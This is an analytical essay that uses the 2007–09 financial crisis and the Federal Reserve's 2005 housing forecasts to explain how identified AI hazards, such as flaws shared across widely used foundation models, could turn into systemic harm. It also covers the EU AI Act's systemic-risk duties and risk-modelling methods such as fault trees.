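# From identified AI hazard to systemic consequences: why risk assessments stop short, and what financial crises teach about going further

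## What separates a hazard from its systemic consequences

Systemic risk assessment means judging whether a fault in one part of a system could impair the whole. Bank regulators developed much of its vocabulary. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) because many firms and public bodies rely on a small number of AI models. An assessment starts from a hazard, such as a flaw in a widely used model. A hazard is a source of possible harm, considered before anyone has estimated how likely the harm is or what its effects would be. The assessment should end with the systemic consequence, which is harm that spreads beyond the firms or users first hit and impairs the whole system. The path from hazard to consequence is hard to trace because the size of a shock is a poor guide to the size of the damage, and the best-documented example of this comes from finance.

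### The dot-com crash and the subprime crisis

Bernanke (2012), in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, described a puzzle. The fall in dot-com share prices after 2000 destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth but brought only a short, mild recession. Subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit records, amounted to well under $1 trillion in 2007 on the data of the time, yet trouble in that market set off a global financial crisis.

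Bernanke was counting all the stock-market wealth of US households, which fell from $18.1 trillion in early 2000 to $9.9 trillion in the third quarter of 2002. Other sources give somewhat different figures. Conversable Economist's *Why Didn't Dot-Com Crash Hurt Like Housing Crash Did* (2011) gives a smaller loss, from $9 trillion to $4.1 trillion in household shareholdings. The OECD put the stock of subprime loans at about $1.3 trillion. On all these figures, the dot-com crash wiped out more wealth than the losses on subprime loans, which ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. World stock markets can lose more than that on paper in a single day without obvious ill effect. Yet the recession of 2001 lasted eight months, and the one that began in December 2007 lasted eighteen.

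While the financial crisis was still under way, Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared subprime losses with the wider economic losses in *The Crisis* (Blanchard, 2009). Subprime losses were estimated at $250 billion as of October 2007. The forecast loss of world output was $4,700 billion, about twenty times as much, and the fall in world stock markets was $26,400 billion, about a hundred times as much.

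Bernanke gave two reasons why the size of the whole housing bust, which eventually wiped out nearly $7 trillion and so rivaled the dot-com crash, does not explain the crisis. First, much of the fall in house prices came after September 2008, when the panic was at its worst, and was probably a result of the crisis. By the third quarter of 2008, household real estate had lost about $4.2 trillion, roughly half of the dot-com losses. Second, even the full $7 trillion would not explain why the dot-com crash, a loss at least as large, had done so little harm a few years before.

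Bernanke's solution is to distinguish triggers from vulnerabilities. A trigger is the event that sets off a crisis, while a vulnerability is a lasting feature of a system that spreads or enlarges a shock. Subprime losses were a trigger. The vulnerabilities he listed included high debt, dependence on short-term funding, poor risk management inside large firms, and gaps in regulation. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still separates shocks from vulnerabilities because shocks are inherently difficult to predict.

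Bernanke thought the two episodes differed mainly in who bore the losses. Dot-com losses were spread across many types of investors, while mortgage losses fell disproportionately on banks, securities dealers and investment vehicles that had borrowed heavily. A hypothetical example shows why this matters. An investor who buys $100 of internet shares with savings, and sees them halve in value, is $50 poorer but owes nobody anything. A dealer that borrowed $95 to buy $100 of mortgage securities is insolvent if they fall 6 percent, and its lenders may lose money too.

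The way these firms borrowed made matters worse. Many relied on repos, short-term loans against securities in which the lender advances the value of the securities less a safety margin. If lenders raise that margin from 5 to 15 percent, the borrower must find another $10 for every $100 of securities it holds. If they refuse to renew the loan, it must repay the whole amount. Either way, it may have to sell securities quickly in a market with few buyers. This forced selling, known as a fire sale, lowers prices. The IMF's *The Perfect Storm* (2009) explains that others who hold the same asset then lose capital and have to sell too.

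Blanchard's account differs on the effect of wide ownership. Before the crisis, he had expected a large set of investors to absorb any fall in house prices. He came to think that wide ownership had itself done damage, because the securities were so complicated that nobody could value them, and people doubted every institution that held them. The two accounts are compatible, because actual losses can be concentrated even when people suspect them everywhere.

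The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi dispute Bernanke's emphasis on banks. They agree that the two crashes destroyed similar amounts of wealth, but in HousingWire's *Tech bubble vs. Housing bubble* their explanation is that the poorest homeowners had very large mortgages and few other assets, and cut their spending when prices fell. They also found that the recession was much more severe in countries where household debt had built up, the University of Chicago Magazine reports. Bernanke tested the rival explanations in 2018, with results summarised in Brookings' *Financial panic and credit disruptions in the 2007-09 crisis*. From daily financial data he built one set of indicators for panic in funding and credit markets and another for housing and the balance sheets of lenders. Only the panic indicators predicted the steep early decline in output and employment on their own. He conceded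 that household finances may change too slowly for his method to capture them, so the test is better evidence about the sudden collapse than about the slow recovery. Both explanations rest on the debts of the people and firms that bore the losses, but they differ on which debtors mattered most.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, Danielsson (2026) argues that a fall in AI asset prices becomes a systemic concern through debt, and that it matters who holds the debt. Pension funds, insurers and bondholders would absorb their own losses, while losses at banks would disrupt credit and payments. It is not yet clear which case applies. The Federal Reserve's report of November 2026, as covered by the Hong Kong news service 信報財經新聞 in *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, put bond issuance for data centres and other advanced computing at $680 billion by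 October. Chip designers and large cloud companies often guarantee or invest in the smaller firms that build these projects. The Federal Reserve thought these arrangements might let the large companies absorb losses in a downturn. They might also mean that those companies have far more at stake than their balance sheets show.

### Basic terms

Everyday speech does not distinguish between several ways a fault can turn into a disaster. Ice on a doorstep is a hazard even if nobody is about to leave the house. The remaining terms describe what may happen once a hazard exists.

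Common exposure means that many parties depend on the same thing, so one fault hits all of them at once. Wedding guests who eat the same spoiled fish fall ill on the same night, though none of them has infected another. Contagion means that distress spreads from one party to others that the original shock did not hit, as when a guest with influenza infects his neighbours at the table and they carry it home to people who were not at the wedding. The two look alike from a distance because both make many people sick, but they call for different remedies. Seating the guests further apart would have slowed the influenza but would not have prevented the food poisoning.

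Amplification happens when responses to a shock make the total damage larger than the shock itself. For example, a rumour of a fuel shortage sends drivers out to fill their tanks, and filling stations run dry even though that week's deliveries are normal. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each helps to cause the next, as when a train breaks down and delays the train behind it, whose crew then arrives too late to run another service.

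In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many institutions had a common exposure because they held the same kinds of mortgage securities. Banks that lost their own funding spread the crisis by contagion when they cut credit to other institutions, including some with no subprime loans. Fire sales amplified the losses and became a cascade where one firm's sales forced the next to sell.

Definitions of systemic risk vary between fields. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compares those used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and finds that they share some features: harm to large parts of a system, a tendency to spread and cascade, and effects that may be irreversible. A costly failure at one firm, or a fraud with many victims, can be serious without meeting that description.

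### Foundation models and monoculture

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different products. Its developer trains it on large collections of text and other data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. A bank that wants an assistant for its customers, or a hospital that wants software to summarise medical notes, can rent access to such a model over the internet and add its own instructions and data. Some developers also publish the weights, so customers can run the model on their own machines. Products built on the same model can share the same weaknesses, even though they may seem unrelated to the people who use them.

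Few organisations can afford to build the most capable models, and Danielsson expects most financial institutions and their supervisors to end up using the same few. This is usually called monoculture, a term from farming, where planting a single crop species raises the risk of total crop failure. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, define algorithmic monoculture strictly, as a single algorithm making all the decisions in a domain. They also warn against condemning it because of the farming analogy alone. The analogy highlights the risk of total failure, but a shared algorithm may also bring benefits that the separate algorithms it replaced lacked.

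For foundation models, it is more useful to define the term loosely, as many decision-makers relying on the same model or on closely similar ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that models from different companies can be similar because their developers use related designs, training methods and data. Counting suppliers can therefore give a misleading picture of how much the models differ. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company.

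The danger people usually have in mind is correlated failure, in which failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose a traveller sets two alarm clocks, each of which fails on one morning in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both clocks fail on one morning in ten thousand. If the clocks share a socket and every failure comes from a power cut, both fail on one morning in a hundred, and the second clock adds no protection. Each clock is as reliable as before, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

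### From the hazard to the consequence

Financial supervisors distinguish microprudential supervision, which looks at each firm separately, from macroprudential supervision, which looks at the safety of the system as a whole. Bernanke said that no US government body had a mandate or enough authority for macroprudential work before the crisis. Much testing of AI models resembles microprudential supervision because, as *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* observes, it checks whether a single deployment improves on some baseline.

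An assessor who has named a hazard still has to find out who depends on it, whether they would fail at the same time, whether that would do harm, how the harm would spread, how people and machines would react, and what state the system would be in at the time. Each question has to be answered separately. Danielsson similarly remarks that a list of triggers is not a systemic-risk analysis.

Suppose a foundation model tends to mistake the early signs of a run on deposits for ordinary fluctuation, and some banks use it to decide how much cash to keep. An assessor lists every bank that uses the model, including those that use it unknowingly through another company's software. The list shows which banks depend on the model, but not whether they would make the same mistake together, because they may feed it different data or employ staff who overrule it. Banks that aren't on the list may use a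 different model with the same weakness.

If the assessor then shows that the errors do coincide, whether they do harm depends on what they are about. Twenty banks misfiling their correspondence on the same morning would be a nuisance, but if they all ran short of cash at once, each would need to borrow just when the others could not lend. The assessor would also have to compare the shared model with whatever the banks would use instead, which might be less accurate. Hedden and Raghavan, for instance, doubt the common complaint that shared hiring and lending software raises the risk of one person being shut out everywhere.

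Whether harm to the banks in the example spreads depends on who has lent to them, who is waiting for their payments, and whether those parties have reserves of their own. Even an exact map of these links would not show whether the result will be a brief disruption or a collapse, because that also depends on how institutions react. In Danielsson's account, an institution facing a shock can stay in the market, and perhaps buy, which steadies prices, or it can run, selling and withdrawing its funding, which makes the crisis worse. Each institution tries to anticipate what the majority will do and to do it first.

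The condition of the system when a shock hits also matters, and Danielsson thinks it matters more than the size of the shock. A cyber attack that stops a bank's payments on a calm day is an expensive technical fault. If the same attack had happened on 1 October 2008, two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, counterparties would have taken a missing payment as a sign that the bank under attack was insolvent. A shock can also do less than its size suggests. Blanchard noted that the very large rise in oil prices from the early 2000s to mid-2008 had little apparent effect on economic activity, although economists typically blame similar rises for the deep recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s. He tentatively suggested that the economy had become less fragile in some respects and more fragile in others.

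## Finding where correct warnings went wrong: the record of 2007 to 2009

A forecast of systemic consequences can fail at any of several steps. An investigator can find the faulty step by comparing what forecasters wrote at each one with what happened. The US housing crash is unusually well suited to this because, by 2005, bank analysts and central bankers already suspected that house prices were too high, and many wrote down what they thought would follow if prices fell.

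### Splitting the forecast into parts

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, asked why so many well-trained analysts had failed to expect the wave of foreclosures in 2007 and 2008. In a foreclosure, a lender takes possession of a home because the borrower has stopped paying. The researchers split the growth of foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

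Here f stands for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time. df/dp is the sensitivity of foreclosures to prices, and dp/dt is the path of prices over time. Foreclosures rise when prices fall, so df/dp is negative, and multiplying it by a negative dp/dt gives an increase in foreclosures.

Suppose each 1 percent fall in house prices adds two foreclosures per thousand homes, and prices fall by 10 percent in a year. Foreclosures then rise by 20 per thousand. An analyst who knew the effect of falling prices but expected a fall of only 2 percent would have forecast a rise of 4. So would an analyst who foresaw the full 10 percent fall but thought each 1 percent would add only 0.4 foreclosures. Their forecasts are equally wrong, but the first analyst misjudged how far prices would fall, while the second misjudged how many borrowers would lose their homes as a result.

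Gerardi and colleagues tested whether an analyst in 2005, with data only up to the end of 2004, could have known the sensitivity. They estimated hazard models, the industry's usual tool, which give the chance that a loan will default at each point in its life. They then fed in the actual path of prices and compared the predicted foreclosures with those that occurred.

Hardly any subprime loans existed before 1998, and house prices had risen ever since, so the researchers also used ownership records from Massachusetts, where prices had fallen in the early 1990s. These records follow each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. Loan records can mislead because they count each refinancing as a success. A borrower who refinances twice and then defaults appears as two good loans and one bad one.

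With Massachusetts data from 2000 to 2004, the model accounted for about 85 percent of foreclosures by the end of 2007 among subprime buyers from 2004, and 63 percent among those from 2005. A version that also used data from the 1990s, which included a fall in house prices, accounted for only a little over half of the foreclosures among the 2004 buyers and a third among the 2005 buyers. The researchers think the versions differed mainly in how much extra risk they assigned to subprime buyers.

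Nicholas Souleles, an economist who commented on the paper, pointed out that extending a curve from rising prices to falling ones depends on the curve's assumed shape. Nobody in 2005 could have known which shape would work. Gerardi and colleagues also concede that an analyst could have found little cause for alarm by choosing the version with the lowest default rates. Their result shows that the data contained a warning of large losses, though a careful analyst would probably still have underestimated them.

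Looser lending explains less of the rise in defaults than many accounts suggest. The average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than even the riskiest category of loans from 2004, so a shift towards riskier kinds of loan cannot explain the rise on its own. But lending standards and house prices interact. In the discussion of the paper, the economist Austan Goolsbee compared subprime loans to a budget airline, which is fine until something goes wrong. Souleles noted that models of this kind offer no unique way to divide the rise in defaults between lending standards and house prices. The equation is more useful for finding a forecaster's mistake than for apportioning the causes of the crisis.

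### What bank analysts expected

The researchers also read what analysts at five large banks, which they refer to by letter, had written between 2004 and 2006. In August 2005, analysts at Bank B set out five scenarios for house prices and gave each a probability.

| Bank B's scenario | House price growth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11 percent over the life of the loans | 15 percent |
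| Modestly aggressive | 8 percent over the life of the loans | 15 percent |
| Base | Slowing to 5 percent by the end of 2005 | 50 percent |
| Pessimistic | 0 percent for three years, then 5 percent | 15 percent |
| Meltdown | −5 percent for three years, then 5 percent | 5 percent |

In the meltdown scenario, the analysts calculated that a package of subprime loans from 2005 would lose 17.1 percent of the money originally lent. House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than the scenario assumed, and by 2008 the implied losses on such packages were between 17 and 22 percent. The analysts had estimated almost exactly how sensitive losses were to house prices. But they did not discuss the consequences of such a meltdown, although their tables implied defaults and downgrades even among highly rated securities.

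A 17.1 percent loss with a 5 percent probability adds less than one percentage point to the expected loss. An investor looking at a single package could accept that in return for a slightly higher interest rate. But the same fall in prices would hit every other package of subprime loans at once, which the expected loss on one package does not show.

Other banks also judged the sensitivity well. In 2006, analysts at Bank C plotted late payments against house price growth. Their curve, extended to a 20 percent fall in prices, gives a delinquency rate of 35 percent. Prices later fell by roughly that much, and the actual rate was 39 percent.

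The rating agency Standard & Poor's was the exception. In September 2005 it tested a 30 percent fall in house prices for half of a pool of loans and a 10 percent fall for the rest. It estimated losses of 5.8 percent and expected no downgrades among the securities it rated as relatively safe. Bank A's analysts ran the same scenario and got more than twice the losses. Both remained optimistic about subprime securities, Standard & Poor's because it thought a fall in prices would do little damage, and Bank A because it thought a fall was unlikely. The economist Deborah Lucas, another commentator on the paper, doubts that the agency misunderstood individual borrowers. She thinks it more likely that it failed to model how far mortgages in the same pool would default together.

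Bank analysts stayed confident in house prices well after prices had begun to fall. Bank A's analysts wrote in December 2005 that national prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Bank C's regular updates reported signs of stabilisation from December 2006 to March 2007. Its November 2007 update was titled "UGLY! Double digit declines in August and September".

In one passage from the autumn of 2005, analysts at Bank A looked beyond losses on the loans and noticed that trouble could spread even if top-rated securities never defaulted. A downgrade would lower the securities' price, and owners that had to value their holdings at market prices would take an immediate loss. According to Gerardi and colleagues, this is almost exactly what happened in the summer of 2007. But the passage was brief, and they found no report from 2005 or 2006 that put the whole story together.

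### The feedback from foreclosures to prices

The equation includes the effect of prices on foreclosures but omits the effect of foreclosures on prices, dp/df. Lenders sell the homes they seize, and more homes for sale means lower prices. Those lower prices cause more foreclosures, which makes the chain a loop.

In the earlier hypothetical, each 1 percent fall in prices brings two foreclosures per thousand homes. If each of these foreclosures lowers prices by a further 0.2 percent, an initial fall of 10 percent brings 20 foreclosures, which lower prices by another 4 percent, which brings 8 more foreclosures, and so on in shrinking rounds. The total fall is 10 / (1 − 2 × 0.2), or about 17 percent. If each foreclosure lowered prices by 0.4 percent, the total would be 50 percent, and at 0.5 percent the rounds would stop shrinking.

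An individual investor has good reason to leave this term out. A fund that owns one in a thousand subprime loans cannot move house prices by foreclosing on its own borrowers, so it takes prices as given. Gerardi and colleagues likewise assume that no single market participant felt able to affect prices. But if every investor reasons this way, nobody's model includes the effect of them all foreclosing together. A company that builds a product on a popular foundation model is in a similar position, because its own choice hardly changes how many others depend on that model.

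The feedback complicates the finding that analysts went wrong on the path of prices. The actual path that Gerardi and colleagues fed into their models already included whatever effect the foreclosures and the wider crisis had on prices. An analyst who ignored the feedback would have expected a smaller fall, so in the record a mistake about dp/df looks like a mistake about dp/dt. The researchers kept the feedback from distorting their estimate of the sensitivity of foreclosures to prices by relying mostly on differences between homeowners in the same area and quarter. They took no position on why prices fell.

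Souleles added that the loop also ran through the financial system. Mortgage losses damaged lenders, and the resulting crisis lowered house prices and raised unemployment, which fed back into the mortgage market. He thought this feedback would have been harder to forecast than the defaults.

### What the Federal Reserve considered in 2005

Central bankers have to think about the whole economy, so one might have expected them to look for such loops. On 29 June 2005 the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, heard five staff presentations on housing, with slides collected in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee June 29-30, 2005 Presentation Materials* (2005). Joshua Gallin, a staff economist, compared house prices with rents and concluded that housing might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent.

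John Williams, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, showed that a 20 percent fall would cut household wealth by $3.6 trillion, or about 30 percent of a year's national output. He simulated three scenarios, each adding a channel to the one before.

| Williams's scenario | What happens | Peak unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in house prices | Households are poorer and save more | About 5.4 percent |
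| With spillovers to demand | Consumers also lose confidence and can borrow less against their homes | About 5.9 percent |
| With falling bond prices | Long-term interest rates also rise by 0.75 percentage points | About 6.1 percent |

These figures assume that the Federal Reserve follows the Taylor rule, a formula that sets interest rates according to inflation and the amount of slack in the economy. Williams found that a central bank that foresaw the trouble could prevent most of the rise in unemployment by cutting rates early, to below 1 percent in the worst scenario. Unemployment rose from about 5 percent at the time of the analysis to 10 percent in October 2009, even though the Federal Reserve had cut rates almost to zero.

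In Williams's scenarios, only households, bond investors and the central bank react to the fall in prices. No lender fails, runs short of cash or stops lending, and nobody has to sell mortgage securities in a hurry.

Andreas Lehnert, who later worked with Gerardi on the study of foreclosures, covered lenders in a separate presentation. He listed the institutions that bore the credit risk and showed that banks had, on average, ample capital. The Federal Reserve's *Material for Special Staff Presentations on Housing Valuations and Monetary Policy* (2005) includes his estimate that only 4 percent of borrowers owed 90 percent or more of the value of their homes, down from 7 percent in September 2003. He also estimated that a 30 percent fall in prices would leave about 35 percent of borrowers owing more than their homes were worth. The slides do not include these exposures in Williams's simulation.

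Some of Lehnert's reassurance depended on the prices that the committee was worried about. An $80,000 loan on a $100,000 house is 80 percent of the house's value. If the price rises to $125,000, the loan is 64 percent of the value, and the borrower looks much safer. A 20 percent fall in prices then puts the loan back at 80 percent.

The committee also took comfort from securitisation, the packaging of loans into securities for sale to investors. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005) record that securitisation had passed much of the risk from newer types of mortgage to other investors. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) quotes a committee member, Susan Bies, who asked where market discipline would come from if banks were passing on both the loans and the risk. She added that supervisors could object if banks were buying the riskiest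 slices of the securities. To answer her question, the staff would have had to trace who owned the securities and whose money had paid for them.

Glenn Rudebusch, also of the San Francisco bank, showed the committee a decision tree in which the possible fallout from a bubble included "a severe financial crisis". Jack Guynn, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, said his staff considered the housing market in his region "an accident waiting to happen". But he then said that local excesses probably did not amount to a systemic national risk, according to the transcript in Salon's *Alan Greenspan's housing bubble coffee break* (2011). The following month the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, judged the consequence by the size of the hazard. He told senators that interest-only and adjustable-rate loans were too small a part of the market to cause serious systemic problems,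 the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fed Won't Target Housing Market*.

In a speech that October, Janet Yellen, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used much the same reasoning as Williams. Yellen (2005), in *Housing Bubbles and Monetary Policy*, asked whether the Federal Reserve should raise interest rates to deflate a housing bubble. She thought it should do so only if a collapse would do exceptionally large damage, if the Federal Reserve could not soften the damage afterwards, and if interest rates were the best tool. She concluded that none of these conditions was met.

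Yellen found that the ratio of house prices to rents was about 38 percent above its long-run average. She estimated that a return to the average would be a shock about half the size of the stock market collapse of 2000 and 2001. It might feel like "a good-sized bump in the road", but she thought the economy could probably absorb it. People would cut their spending gradually as their wealth fell, which would give the Federal Reserve time to lower interest rates. She did not predict that prices would fall, and she suggested that tighter supervision might be a better remedy than higher interest rates. Her estimate of the damage was based on household wealth, and she did not mention losses at banks or a loss of funding.

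### Four explanations

Economists still disagree about why people who had identified the hazard misjudged its effects. Kling, in *The 2008 Financial Crisis*, notes that the ten members of the official US inquiry produced three accounts of the crisis. Four explanations bear most directly on the forecasts: people may have underestimated the probability that prices would fall, they may have left out the channels through which a fall would do harm, their incentives or institutions may have kept them from seeing the danger, or the crisis may have been impossible to predict.

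Gerardi and Willen, with Christopher Foote, argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) that borrowers and investors had the wrong probabilities for house prices but behaved sensibly given what they believed. Someone who expects prices to keep rising has good reason to buy the largest house possible, and an investor who expects the same has good reason to provide the money. Bank B's scenarios fit this account well. So does Jan Hatzius's recollection, in the discussion of the earlier paper, that most market analysts he had talked to refused to believe national prices could fall. Foote and colleagues place their account within a wider literature on distorted beliefs, which includes work by Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer on how investors come to neglect unlikely risks.

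Lucas doubts that the reports reveal what people believed. Banks use research reports to sell securities, and a bank that predicted a housing crash would have been telling its clients not to buy. She puts more weight on market data. By 2004, the extra interest that investors demanded on risky corporate debt had fallen to less than half its historical average, while issues of such debt had grown sharply. She concludes that many investors knew large losses were possible and accepted the risk. This evidence is indirect, since low interest on risky debt could also mean that investors expected few defaults.

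Bernanke (2014), by contrast, emphasises missing channels. He said in a speech that policymakers had known house prices might fall, but that the mild recession after the dot-com crash had shaped their expectations of the effects. They did not foresee how the losses would interact with weaknesses in the financial system. He was judging his own institution, so his account needs some caution, but the slides from June 2005 support it. Williams assumed a fall of 20 percent, about as much as prices had fallen by the spring of 2008, and still got a mild result. Giving that fall a higher probability would not have made the result worse. The Federal Reserve's leaders also misjudged the probability. Soon after becoming chairman, Bernanke (2006) expected house prices to keep rising, only more slowly.

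The incentive explanation is that people in the mortgage business knew the loans were bad but earned fees by passing them on. If so, they should have escaped the losses. Foote and colleagues point out that these intermediaries instead lost so much that they nearly brought down the financial system in 2008. A Hoover Institution article similarly argues that firms such as Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers lost too much to have been deliberately dumping risk on others. These losses do not rule out the incentive explanation, because a firm can lose money on a policy that has paid its staff well. Charles Schultze, another participant in the discussion of the earlier paper, observed that risk looks different to an employee who can collect bonuses for four or five good years and then miss one or two.

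A better test is what these people did with their own money. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) compares the home purchases and sales of mid-level managers in the securitisation business from 2004 to 2006 with those of lawyers and of stock analysts who did not cover housing. Managers who expected a crash should have sold their homes or put off buying. On average, the managers did neither, and some groups bought aggressively. This is strong evidence that they did not see the crash coming. It does not settle whether their pay had encouraged their beliefs, and it provides little evidence about the people who ran the firms.

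Institutions can also fail when nobody has a bad motive. Golub and colleagues searched the committee's transcripts from 2003 to 2007 and found that members rarely mentioned subprime loans or the related derivatives before 2007, while inflation-related terms usually appeared hundreds of times per meeting. They found no evidence that the financial industry had captured the Federal Reserve, and partly blame organisational routines that kept attention on inflation and made dissenting opinions less influential. In an article for VoxEU, they reported that only 12 of 14,253 Federal Reserve documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose rescue the Federal Reserve had brokered in 1998.

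*Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) also examines why the committee was so slow to recognise the crisis. A summary of the research, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2014), explains that even in December 2007 members could not connect housing, subprime loans and mortgage securities. The sociologists attribute this to the committee's reliance on macroeconomic theory. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office criticised the IMF on similar grounds in 2011, finding groupthink, departments that worked in isolation, and little incentive for staff to voice contrary views.

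These institutional findings help explain why the channels were missing. At the June 2005 meeting, one economist had figures on lenders and another had a simulation of the economy. Someone needed to ask how the simulation's results would change if the lenders got into trouble.

The last explanation is that nobody could have predicted the crisis. Foote and colleagues partly accept this. They write that at the peak of the boom, researchers could not use economic theory to determine where prices were going or whether they were about to fall. They conclude that policymakers should make housing finance able to withstand large price movements, instead of trying to correct incentives that may not have been the cause. Their argument applies to the timing and likelihood of a fall in prices, but less well to what a fall would do, which Bank B's analysts estimated accurately for their own securities.

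The explanations fit different forecasters. Bank B correctly estimated how much a package of loans would lose if house prices fell, but it gave that fall a low probability. The Federal Reserve's staff estimated the fall in prices about right but left out most of the damage to lenders. A better estimate of the probability of the fall would have helped Bank B, while the Federal Reserve also needed a model in which lenders could fail.

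### Warnings that no crisis followed

All this evidence comes from a case in which disaster happened, which makes the warnings look better than they may have seemed at the time. Lucas points out that the fact that a crisis occurred does not by itself show what probability analysts should have given it. If an analyst assigns a 5 percent probability to each of twenty unrelated disasters, one of them should happen on average. Bank B's estimate may have been too low, but one meltdown does not prove that it was.

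To judge how reliable a kind of warning is, an investigator also needs to know how often people gave it and nothing followed. In the June 2005 materials, for example, Rudebusch applied his decision tree to the stock market of 1999 and 2000, using the answers economists could have given at the time. A bubble was identifiable, at least in some sectors, and severe fallout from financial instability was possible when it burst. The bubble did burst, but no financial crisis followed. A study of 2008 alone would miss this case, in which people could have identified the hazard correctly and still overestimated its consequences.

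Members at the same meeting had many hazards to consider. Several worried about the large federal budget and trade deficits and how a correction might come, but the crisis two years later started in mortgages. Acting on early warnings can also do harm. Yellen recalled in her speech that the Federal Reserve had suspected a stock market bubble as early as 1996, about four years before prices peaked. A policymaker who had acted on that first suspicion would have held back the economy for years.

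Investigators can avoid some of the hindsight problem by checking conditional forecasts, which cover what will happen if prices fall but not whether they will fall. These forecasts can be tested in calm times. In April 2006, analysts at Bank C compared cities with different rates of house price growth. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by only 6 percent since borrowers took out their loans, 20 percent of borrowers were behind on their payments. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88 percent, only 2 percent were behind. The comparison showed before the national crash that foreclosures depended heavily on prices.

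Such comparisons cannot measure feedback through the financial system. When prices stagnate in one city, its lenders can still borrow from investors elsewhere and sell securities to buyers who have suffered no losses. A nationwide fall in prices can remove that outside support when every lender needs it.

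## Stating the hazard and mapping who depends on it

In 2005 the analysts at Bank B worked out how a fall in house prices would affect one package of loans, but not what would happen if every package lost value at once. Similarly, European law requires developers of AI models to assess the systemic risks of their own models but does not require them to combine their results. An assessor who wants to go further has to state the hazard exactly and then find out who depends on it, including organisations that do not know they do.

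### What European law asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, when those models pose "systemic risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* sets out the three conditions a risk must meet to count as systemic. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it.

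High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed other definitions in the Act but not the definition of systemic risk.

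*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* considers several readings of the word "specific" in the Act's definition and concludes that a risk probably counts as systemic only if it is clearly greater in the most advanced models than in others. A flaw that older models share to the same degree would then fall outside the definition, however much harm it did. An outage at a popular provider would probably fall outside it too, since less advanced models can go offline just as easily. A model can also drop out of the systemic-risk category when better rivals appear, even though the same banks and hospitals still use it. The paper recommends separating the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which developers to regulate, which the Act combines. Legislators may have good reasons to exempt small companies, but those companies' models can still cause harm.

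The Act's duties are general, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to meet them. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, but they warned in an accompanying statement that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

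A developer that signs the Code agrees to identify the systemic risks of its model, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, reduce them and start again. It must do this at least before it puts the model on the market. The analysis has five elements, which may overlap:

- gathering information that does not depend on the model, such as market analyses and records of past incidents
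- testing the model
- modelling the risk
- estimating the risk
- monitoring the model after release

Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. It must write scenarios for each risk, but the Code covers this duty in a single sentence and lets the signatory decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

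### Methods for tracing a hazard to a harm

A scenario here is a step-by-step account of how a hazard could lead to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines risk modelling as the combination of such scenarios with estimates of each one's likelihood and severity. It finds that most published estimates of AI risk do neither part fully. Developers mainly measure what their models can do, such as how well they find weaknesses in software. The paper treats these test scores as inputs to a risk model, because they give neither a probability nor an amount of harm. An AI model that scores twice as high on a hacking test does not necessarily cause twice as much damage, since the damage also depends on who uses it, against whom, and how well the victims have protected themselves. Published scenarios tend to cover one area, such as cyber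 attacks, and usually end before the final harm.

Safety engineers build scenarios in several ways, and a small example shows how three of them differ. Suppose a bank screens payments for fraud with a tool built on one developer's model and keeps a second tool, built on another developer's model, as a fallback.

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event, here a day without screening, and works back through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. The bank loses its screening only if both tools fail. Each tool fails if there is a failure in either its model or its cloud host, the company that rents out the computing power it runs on. Suppose the model fails on 0.8 percent of days and the host on 0.2 percent, so that each tool fails on about 1 percent. If the tools have separate hosts, the bank loses both on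 about one day in 10,000. If they share a host, it loses both on about one day in 480, roughly twenty times as often. An analyst who does not know about the shared host will draw the wrong tree and underestimate the risk.

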